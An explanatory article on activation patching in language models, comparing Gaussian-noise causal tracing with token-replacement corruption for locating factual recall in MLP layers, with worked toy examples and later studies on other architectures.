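# Gaussian Noise versus Token Replacement in Locating Factual Recall in Language Models

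## How activation patching looks for the parts of a model that recall a fact

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model an answer depends on. A researcher copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call it a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, part by part, how neural networks compute their outputs. One of its best-known uses is looking for the place in a model's weights that a fact comes from, for example when the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

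Two versions of activation patching give different results about where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, corrupted the subject's name with random noise and then tested which internal states, when restored, brought back the right answer. Their results pointed to MLP layers (one of the two kinds of layer in these models) in the middle of the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped in another real subject instead of adding noise and found a much weaker peak in those layers. Both experiments use the same basic procedure, most of which follows from how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns a prompt into a prediction.

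### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, the pieces of text that make up its fixed vocabulary, and an unusual name takes several of them. In a worked prompt from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the tokenizer of the model Ministral splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Other models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports four tokens for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The last subject token is the final token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower".

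For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding. This is a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Models of the GPT-2 family add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. The result then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which both teams ran their main experiments on facts. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at each position:

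$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any point it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can patch the model by replacing one term, say the MLP's contribution at layer 20, and leaving the other terms as they are.

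Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the normalised state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

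Because of the one-way rule, the model has processed only "The E" at the position of "E", and many names could begin that way. "Tower" is the first position whose state can depend on the whole name. The model makes its prediction at "in", whose embedding contains nothing about towers or France. So whatever the model retrieves about the Eiffel Tower has to reach that position through attention, either directly from the subject or through the tokens in between.

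At the end of the stack the model multiplies the final state at "in" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, the step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) places last before sampling. If $z_o$ is the logit of token $o$,

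$$P(o) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Logits have no natural zero: adding 1 to all of them leaves every probability where it was. Only the gaps between them carry meaning.

### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

A patching experiment on a fact takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the internal states at every layer and position, and records the probability of "Paris".
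2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject and lets the model compute as usual. The probability of "Paris" normally falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher starts from the same damaged input, but at one chosen layer and position overwrites the state with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point then recomputes without further interference.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, restoring the state was enough to recover the answer in that damaged setting. The researcher repeats the third run for each layer and position of interest and records the effects in a grid, which papers usually show as a heatmap.

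When a researcher restores one state, other states in the run remain damaged. If the researcher restores the MLP output at "Tower" in layer 20, the positions of "E", "iff" and "el" still hold damaged states, and attention heads in later layers can draw on them. The residual stream at "Tower" is also a sum of one clean term and many damaged ones. A large effect therefore means that the clean term strongly influenced the output despite a good deal of wrong or missing information.

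A restored state also includes the results of earlier layers' computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component in a late layer has received clean input from all the earlier layers. The stored MLP output from layer 20 therefore depends on twenty layers of clean processing of the name, and restoring it brings back part of what those layers computed. Restoring the entire residual stream at "Tower" brings back all of it. In the extreme case, restoring the last layer's state at the last token always recovers the original prediction in full, since the output depends on nothing else. An effect at layer 20 shows that the needed information was present there, but not how much of the computation happened at that layer and how much happened in earlier ones.

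The middle run is needed because copying a clean state into a clean run changes nothing. It provides a damaged baseline that lacks what the model needs for the answer, and every restoration effect is measured from that baseline. Creating the baseline requires a rule for damaging the run, and the dispute about factual recall is largely over two such rules, Gaussian noise and token replacement.

Gaussian-noise corruption adds random numbers from a normal distribution to the embeddings of the subject tokens, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The prompt text stays the same, but the first layer no longer receives the vectors for "Eiffel Tower".

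Token-replacement corruption swaps the subject for another real subject with the same number of tokens. The corrupted prompt might be "The Colosseum is in", which is an ordinary prompt with its own answer, "Rome".

Causal tracing, in the strict sense, is the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced, which uses Gaussian noise to corrupt the run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name because other researchers use it for any experiment that puts clean states into a corrupted run.

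The rule also determines which information the experiment traces. A prompt about the Colosseum is in English, has a landmark as its subject, and is about a location. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" holds all of these fixed and traces only the identity of the landmark. Patching between an English and an Italian version would trace the language instead, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would trace which property of the landmark the model has to recall. When the subject is replaced, a component that only registers "this is a famous building" should show no effect, because both landmarks are famous buildings. Noise doesn't guarantee this, because it may remove the landmark's identity, the fact that it is a landmark, and perhaps any sign that the prompt contains a name.

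### Measuring what a restored state brings back

Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\text{restored}}(o)$ for its probability in the restored run. The total effect is the drop that the corruption causes:

$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The restoration effect is the part of that drop that one restored state wins back:

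$$\text{restoration effect} = P_{*,\text{restored}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues call the restoration effect the indirect effect and average both quantities over many prompts. The restoration effect can be negative, which means that restoring the clean state made the correct answer less likely than it was with the damage alone.

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. To isolate the drug's effect through the aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to language models in a study of gender bias, with neurons and attention heads playing the role of the aspirin.

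The other common measure uses logits. Take the correct answer $r$ ("Paris") and a chosen wrong answer $r'$ ("Rome"), and subtract:

$$LD = z_r - z_{r'} = \ln\frac{P(r)}{P(r')}$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. On the 145 prompt pairs that Zhang and Nanda assembled, GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49.0% and an average logit difference of 6.85. A gap of that size makes the right token roughly 940 times as probable as the wrong one. To compare prompts with each other, they rescale the effect:

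$$\frac{LD_{\text{restored}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This normalised form is 0 when restoring the state changes nothing and 1 when it recovers the full clean difference, though it can also fall outside that range. Under token replacement, the wrong answer $r'$ is the answer to the replaced prompt. Adding noise does not define a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda use the same $r'$, "Rome", for the noised prompt to keep the comparison fair.

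This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the measures behave. It has a vocabulary of three tokens, a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, and three restored runs.

| Run (all numbers invented) | Logit: Paris | Logit: Rome | Logit: London | P(Paris) | Logit difference | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.965 | 4 | 1 |
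| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.018 | −4 | 0 |
| Restored at layer 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.114 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Restored at layer 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.468 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restored at layer 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total effect in probability is 0.965 − 0.018 = 0.947. Restoring layer 10 recovers about 0.10 of this, and restoring layer 20 recovers about 0.45, so layer 20 looks more than four times as important by probability. By logit difference it looks exactly twice as important, because restoring layer 10 moves the difference by 2 and restoring layer 20 moves it by 4, out of a possible 8. The two measures disagree because softmax turns the same step in logits into a small change in probability when the answer's logit is far below its competitor's, and a large change when the two are nearly equal.

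Layer 30 is a trap. The logit of "Paris" never moved from its corrupted value. All that happened is that "Rome" collapsed, and the normalised measure still awards half marks. Heimersheim and Nanda, who trust the logit difference more than the other measures, warn about exactly this: a patch that merely breaks the model flattens its output, and flattening hurts the wrong answer most. Their remedy is to check the individual logits as well. (With three tokens, probability falls into the same trap. With a realistic vocabulary of tens of thousands, a flat output would leave "Paris" with next to nothing.)

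In the same toy model, a restored run's score depends on the corrupted baseline. Suppose we had corrupted the prompt with noise instead of swapping in the Colosseum, and the noise had left all three logits at 3. The corrupted logit difference would then be 0 instead of −4. A restored run with a difference of 2 between "Paris" and "Rome" would score (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 against the Colosseum baseline but (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.5 against the noise baseline.

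### Restoring clean states and inserting damaged ones

The three runs above put clean states into a damaged run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. In the opposite direction, which they call noising, a researcher inserts damaged states into a clean run to find out which of them destroy the answer. Both terms apply whether the damaged states come from Gaussian noise or token replacement. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the answer back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer.

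Restoring a component in the damaged run and damaging it in the clean run can give different pictures of which components matter. Suppose components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), restoring A or B alone in the damaged run does nothing because the other is still damaged, but damaging either one in the clean run makes the model lose the answer. If C needs only one input (an OR gate), restoring either one is enough to recover the answer, while damaging only one has no effect because C still gets the input it needs from the other.

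| | Restore A or B alone | Restore C | Damage A or B alone | Damage C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no change | answer returns | answer lost | answer lost |
| C = A OR B | answer returns | answer returns | no change | answer lost |

An experiment that only restores activations therefore misses A and B in the AND circuit, and one that only damages activations misses them in the OR circuit. In either case, a researcher who ran only that experiment would report that C alone is responsible for the output.

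Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of the AND case. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt is random English words, damaging finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while restoring finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean output already includes the head's contribution, so restoring it makes the head seem unnecessary.

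OR gates appear in real models as backups. On sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary" to the output. When researchers disable one of these heads, a previously inactive head takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so disabling the original head still has a measurable effect, but the head looks less important than it is.

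Gates are the simplest case of a wider problem. The effect of one component can depend on the state of another. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the same patch may have a different effect once an earlier head has changed. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one place at a time generally cannot detect this, because two different mechanisms can give the same result for every single-place patch and different results when two components change together. The interaction may well be small. When they directly tested one connection between two heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. But that is only one connection in a circuit for names, and facts may behave differently.

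In their experiments on facts, Zhang and Nanda restore clean states in a damaged run, as Meng and colleagues do in theirs. Both sets of experiments therefore test whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and both would tend to miss components that work only in combination. Since both patch in the same direction, the direction of patching cannot be why their results disagree.

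## The Gaussian-noise experiments that pointed to middle MLP layers

Meng and colleagues describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the object. Their main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall correctly. They found these by using the model to continue sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset of facts they compiled for the same paper, always taking the most probable next token. They kept a text if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, and cut it off just before the object to make the prompt.

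This is a fairly weak test of knowledge. The correct answer was the model's top prediction, but its probability averaged only 27.0%, compared with 49.0% on the prompts Zhang and Nanda later assembled.

For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues used noise of three standard deviations, with ten different draws for each text. The average probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points, the total effect, to 8.47%. Part of that 8.47% probably doesn't depend on the subject. For instance, a prompt about someone's native language makes a handful of languages likely whoever the person is.

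A rough calculation shows how little of the name survives. Suppose the noise is $s$ times as large as the usual spread of the embeddings, and the embeddings average out close to zero. In a space with hundreds of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given embedding, so the squared lengths simply add, and the name's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

With $s = 3$, that share is a tenth, so the first layer receives a vector that is about three times its usual length and points mostly in a random direction.

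### Where clean states brought the answer back

Meng and colleagues restored one full state at a time and found strong effects in two places, which they call the late site and the early site. The late site is the last token of the prompt in the last layers. An effect there was expected because the model makes its prediction from that position. The early site, the last subject token in the middle layers, was the new discovery. Its effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 (counting from 0 to 47), nearly half of the total effect. However, an appendix to the same paper gives the restored probability at that layer as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.

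To separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention, Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention layer, which generally had negligible effect. They inferred that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at once, from four below a chosen layer to five above it. The width of this window affects how large the peak looks.

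| What they restored | Where | Gain in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One full state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 points |

The case for MLPs rests on their larger effect at the last subject token, 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. This applies only to that position, since attention at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than MLPs had at the subject. The 6.6 points were also measured for layers 13 to 22 together, so "layer 17" is the middle of a ten-layer band, and the experiment doesn't show which layers in the band produced the effect.

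These are averages at fixed places in the network, but the best place varied from text to text. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective run of ten MLP outputs separately for each text, the average restored probability was 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed place. Some of this difference is due to selection, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too large. But the effect does seem to peak in different layers for different facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Existing methods for editing facts changed layers 4 to 9 of that model, based on averaged tracing results. For many of the 652 facts, the effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

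### Freezing the MLP outputs

A strong effect at layer 15 doesn't show whether the model had recalled "Paris" by then or had only identified the subject as the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to this question.

They first recorded each MLP's output at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token, as before, but held the later MLP outputs there at their recorded values. The restored state could still influence the answer through attention, but not through the later MLPs at that position.

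The effect disappeared for clean states in the lowest layers but hardly changed for those in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such transition.

These results suggest that a low-layer state at "Tower" identifies the subject, and that MLPs in later layers have to process this state before it can help produce "Paris". By the higher layers they have done so, and attention can carry the result to the end of the prompt. These results are stronger evidence than the size of a restoration effect alone, because they show both that the MLPs' clean outputs help and that information has to pass through the MLPs.

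However, the MLPs had computed the frozen outputs from a noised name, so freezing them also kept adding corrupted information to a state that had just been repaired. The attention experiment only partly controls for this. It kept adding corrupted attention outputs without the same result, but attention contributed much less at that position.

The results also fit a second account, in which the middle MLPs combine "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower" into a representation of a single landmark, and some later component turns that representation into "Paris". On this account too, restoring the middle MLPs would bring back the answer, and freezing them would block it. The experiment shows that MLP computation at the last subject token is needed in the noised run, but it does not show whether that computation retrieves the city or identifies the building.

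### The localization hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Each MLP in the middle layers takes in a state that encodes the subject and puts out properties that the model has memorised about it. The outputs of successive MLPs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. Their hypothesis places the recall of facts

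1. in the MLP modules,
2. at specific middle layers,
3. at the last subject token.

In a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in", the words "is in" come after the subject, so an MLP at "Tower" has no information about which property is needed. Under the proposed mechanism, it would have to retrieve the city along with other properties, such as the height or the architect, and later steps would select the city.

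They also proposed that nothing else about the arrangement of the middle layers matters. Earlier work had found that reordering transformer layers changes behaviour very little, and they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. Part 2 of the hypothesis therefore concerns a range of layers and does not assign each fact to its own layer.

A separate claim concerns the weights. The MLP's second matrix, $W$, multiplies a vector $k$ to give the output $v$:

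$$Wk = v$$

Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as an associative memory. $W$ stores many key-value pairs, in which the key $k$ identifies a subject and the value $v$ holds information about that subject. On this view, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is stored in the weights of the middle MLPs.

Causal tracing does not directly test whether the MLPs store facts, because it changes activations and leaves the weights as they were. A computation can be necessary for producing a fact without containing it. For example, the MLPs might only put the subject's name together. Meng and colleagues therefore tested storage separately by changing the weights of one middle layer to insert new facts, a method known as rank-one model editing.

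### Names whose last token was not decisive

Meng and colleagues published several exceptions to part 3 of the hypothesis. For example, they traced two very similar sentences about Microsoft products. In the sentence about the file system NTFS, the MLPs at the last letter of the name were decisive, as the hypothesis predicts. In the one about Windows Media Player, the last words of the name mattered little. The effect was at "Windows", and some of the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media".

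The trace for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, which are in Tokyo, showed the same pattern, and the decisive word was "Mitsubishi". In the trace for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame". In one of these two traces, restoring clean states at the final token of the name even lowered the probability of the right answer.

Each of these names has an early word that nearly determines the answer. "Windows" is enough to identify Microsoft, and a French title is a good hint about where someone died. This suggests a looser version of part 3, in which the model retrieves a property at the first token where the name is specific enough, which for most names is the last token.

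The case of Madame de Montesson also makes it unclear what counts as recall, since a model could guess France from "Madame" without knowing anything about the woman. The noise corrupts the title along with the rest of the name, so the trace looks the same whether the model is remembering or guessing. In another low-confidence example, no run of MLP outputs inside the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to infer from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano.

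### The same experiment in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In all of them, the MLPs at the last subject token had large effects, though the peak fell in different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the earliest layers was also more important at that token than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because these two models have fewer layers, 28 and 44 respectively, and so need to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two.

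Later work found this effect of early attention again, and more strongly in some models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models with noise of three standard deviations, using 100 correctly answered facts. Most models in the GPT and LLaMA families showed the familiar MLP effects at the last subject token. Qwen models and the versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen showed strong effects from attention in the earliest layers as well. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on LLaMA did not, which suggests that the pattern comes from the base model.

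Choe and colleagues' follow-up tests gave conflicting results about how much this attention matters. They first froze the layers with the most concentrated effects, holding them at their corrupted values, much as Meng and colleagues had done. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, freezing attention reduced the restoration effect by only 8.25%, while freezing MLPs reduced it by 83.55%. They then set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 next tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention in Qwen caused a large drop in this count. They trust the second test more, because information can take other routes around a frozen attention layer, but the first test indicates that MLPs are essential in Qwen too. Both results would make sense if early attention gathers the tokens of the name and MLPs then process the result.

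The word "middle" has held up less well. The MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is about a third of the way up the network. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) reported a peak at layer 4 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and describes the early MLPs as the usual site of factual recall. Restoring the MLP output at layer 4 raised the probability of the right answer by 0.549 on average. The procedure restores one layer at a time, which had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL.

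Huang and colleagues studied facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year, and noised the subject and the date separately. When they noised the subject, they found the early MLP site. When they noised the date, the effect at the last subject token was negligible, and the information travelled to the end of the prompt mainly through attention, with a peak of 0.356 at layer 10. The locations they found therefore depended on which words they noised, even though the model and the facts were the same.

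They also found a mismatch between where tracing shows a strong effect and where the model needs the information. After editing the model, they blocked the attention that carries the date. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15, where it is most active, did not harm the model's ability to give the right answer for each date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut their measure of that ability from 74.0 to 23.0.

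#### Masked diffusion models

In June 2026 two groups applied noise tracing to language models that differ more from GPT-2. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with an answer made entirely of blank tokens and fill in the blanks over several steps. In these models every position can draw on every other, including later ones. The last subject token therefore loses its obvious advantage, because an earlier token such as "E" can also draw on "Tower".

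The researchers compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two autoregressive models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. They set the noise to three standard deviations of each model's subject-token embeddings and used a ten-layer restoration window for MLPs and attention. All four models showed the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. The result is more informative for LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, than for Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the pattern.

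The peak was much weaker in the diffusion models, and lower confidence in the answers does not explain the difference. Park and Jo grouped facts by the probability of the right answer in the clean run and compared the models within each group. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

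They also checked the site with two methods that don't use noise. The first multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability to estimate its contribution. The second set the MLP outputs of ten layers to zero in an otherwise clean run. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. This is good evidence that the site in these two models is not just an artifact of the noise, although zeroing ten layers is also a drastic intervention.

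#### Mixture-of-experts models

The second group studied models that replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model that uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer and a Mixtral model that uses 2 of 8. They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject, drawn once per fact, and measured the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

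In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of the experts at layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average, about a sixth of the drop caused by the noise. One expert accounted for roughly half of that gain. In Mixtral, the gains were largest around the middle layers, with a gain of 0.457 at layer 19. No single expert stood out, but the pair the model had selected did better on average than other pairs.

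These results concern the late site. Lu and colleagues restored states only at the final position of the prompt, so their experiment did not test the claim about the last subject token.

#### Other uses

Researchers also use noise tracing for other purposes. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to choose which MLP layers to alter so that a model forgets dangerous or copyrighted material. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) adopts the settings of three standard deviations and ten draws to study how an analyst's presentation influences a model's numerical estimate, a question that has little to do with stored facts.

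### Changing the noise

Meng and colleagues asked whether their results depended on the exact form of the corruption, and tried several others.

Noise of one standard deviation made the total effect so small that restoring a state could recover almost nothing. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations gave the same general pattern as the usual noise, but with smaller effects. The calculation above predicts this order. The name accounts for half of the squared length under noise of one standard deviation, a quarter under the uniform noise (which has a standard deviation of about 1.73), and a tenth under the usual noise.

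They also drew noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This produced the same pattern with smaller effects. By the calculation, this noise should have been about as weak as noise of one standard deviation, because its overall variance is the same. It was still strong enough to produce the pattern, which suggests that its direction or non-zero mean matters as well as its size.

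In another check, they added noise to the token after the subject as well as the subject. This tested whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last damaged position. The effects shrank somewhat, since the model had also lost part of the relation, but remained concentrated at the last subject token and in its MLPs.

Noise size varies more across studies than the phrase "three standard deviations" suggests. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used noise of 0.025, chosen to match the size of the model's embeddings. Hase and colleagues used 0.094 for the same model and describe this as following Meng and colleagues. These cannot both be three standard deviations of the same embeddings. If 0.094 is, then 0.025 is only about 0.8 standard deviations, which is in the range that proved too weak in GPT-2 XL. Peak heights from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

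Lu and colleagues measured the influence of noise size more systematically by keeping the Qwen3 expert from their main experiment and varying only the noise. The last column below is their average effect divided by their average drop.

| Noise, in standard deviations | Average drop in logit difference | Average effect of restoring the expert | Effect as a share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
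| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The effect more than quadruples as the noise rises from one to two standard deviations, but its share of the damage barely changes. For this expert, at least, stronger noise makes the effect easier to see without making the component look more important. The test covers only one expert at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the MLPs at the last subject token behave the same way.

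For one comparison that didn't require adding noise to the subject, Meng and colleagues computed integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each internal state. The maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs. They took this as a sign that causal tracing is more informative. It could equally mean that the clear pattern from causal tracing depends partly on how that method works, although the gradient measure that Park and Jo later used in diffusion models did agree with tracing.

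Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts only by adding random vectors to the embeddings. They varied the noise's size, its distribution and the tokens they added it to, but they never replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Their checks therefore cannot separate the effect of losing the landmark's identity from the effect of losing whatever else the noise removes.

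## Replacing the subject with another real subject

Zhang and Nanda ran the comparison missing from those checks. Token replacement requires matching pairs of facts, so they compiled a dataset of 145 pairs, called PairedFacts.

### Building the pairs

All the prompts come from Meng and colleagues' own data, either CounterFact or the 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already recalled correctly. The two prompts in a pair express the same relation, have the same number of tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer, and have different answers. These are the four pairs that Zhang and Nanda print as samples:

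| First prompt | Answer | Second prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of | Kyoto |
| Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of | baseball | Don Shula professionally plays the sport of | football |
| Wii MotionPlus is developed by | Nintendo | Chromebook Pixel is developed by | Google |
| Schreckhorn belongs to the continent of | Europe | Afghanistan belongs to the continent of | Asia |

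Because the two prompts are the same length, every position in one has a counterpart in the other. A researcher can save the state at "Tower" and insert it at "Temple", which occupies the same position in the other prompt. This matters in GPT-2 because its states also encode their position.

The model has to be able to recall both facts. If GPT-2 XL couldn't recall where Kinkakuji Temple is, the corrupted prompt would produce no firm answer of its own, and the swap would work more like deleting the subject. GPT-2 XL's recall of these facts is only moderately firm, with an average of 49.0% for the correct answer, compared with 50.1% for GPT-J and 41.1% for GPT-2 Large.

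Both prompts are ordinary and true, so either can serve as the clean prompt, which isn't possible when one of them is corrupted with noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore use every pair twice. They restore states from the Eiffel Tower run in the Kinkakuji run and look for "Paris", then do the reverse and look for "Kyoto". This doubles the data and should also offset some bias. A model may give "Paris" a higher probability than "Kyoto" whatever the subject, because the word is more common. The same change in logits then changes the probability by different amounts in the two directions, and averaging the results keeps either direction from dominating.

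The matching in the samples is also fairly loose. The Schreckhorn is a mountain and Afghanistan is a country, so swapping them changes the kind of subject as well as the continent. In the Eiffel Tower pair, only one prompt begins with "The". That article lines up with the first token of "Kinkakuji", so the swap changes the article along with the name.

### What a swap removes and what it keeps

Restoring a component's output in effect adds the difference between its clean and corrupted values:

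$$\Delta m = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

When one landmark is swapped for another, anything a component's two outputs have in common cancels, so a component that registers only "famous building" shows no effect. Under noise, the difference between the outputs also includes any shared information that the noise destroyed.

A toy model shows how this affects the results. It has two components that write directly to the logits. The category component adds 3 to the logit of every city if the subject is a landmark. The city component adds 3 to the logit of the landmark's own city. The vocabulary has three words, "Paris", "Kyoto" and "the", and the logit of "the" is always 2. Suppose noise reduces both components' outputs to zero.

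| Run (all numbers invented) | Logit: Paris | Logit: Kyoto | Logit: the | P(Paris) | Paris minus Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.936 | 3 |
| Swapped | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.047 | −3 |
| Swapped, category restored | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.047 | −3 |
| Swapped, city restored | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.936 | 3 |
| Noised | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Noised, category restored | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.422 | 0 |
| Noised, city restored | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.705 | 3 |

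After the swap, restoring the category component has no effect, because Kinkakuji Temple is also a landmark and the swap leaves that component's output correct. Restoring the city component raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.89, reversing the whole drop. After adding noise, restoring the category component raises the probability by 0.32, and restoring the city component raises it by 0.60.

A researcher who used noise would report two components, and one who used replacement would report only one. Both would be right, because the category component helps the model answer with a city instead of "the" but does not help it choose Paris over Kyoto. The noise experiment shows what helps the model get from an unrecognisable name to "Paris", while the replacement experiment shows what makes it answer "Paris" and not "Kyoto".

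Measuring the logit difference removes this disagreement. The category component raises both cities' logits equally, so restoring it after noise leaves the difference between them at 0. But Zhang and Nanda found a gap between the two corruptions with both measures, so shared information that simply adds to the logits can't be the whole explanation in GPT-2 XL.

If the components interact, the methods can disagree by either measure. Suppose a later attention head acts as an AND gate, reading out the city only when the category signal is also present. Restoring the city component would then bring back "Paris" after a swap but do nothing after noise, because the noise would also have removed the category signal. In this case, noise would understate the city component's importance instead of exaggerating it.

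A swap also changes more than the property in the prompt. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple changes the country, the age of the building and everything else the model associates with the name. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. One swap replaces the software SLIB with JDeveloper in two questions, about its developer and its programming language. For JDeveloper, the answers are Oracle Corporation and Java.

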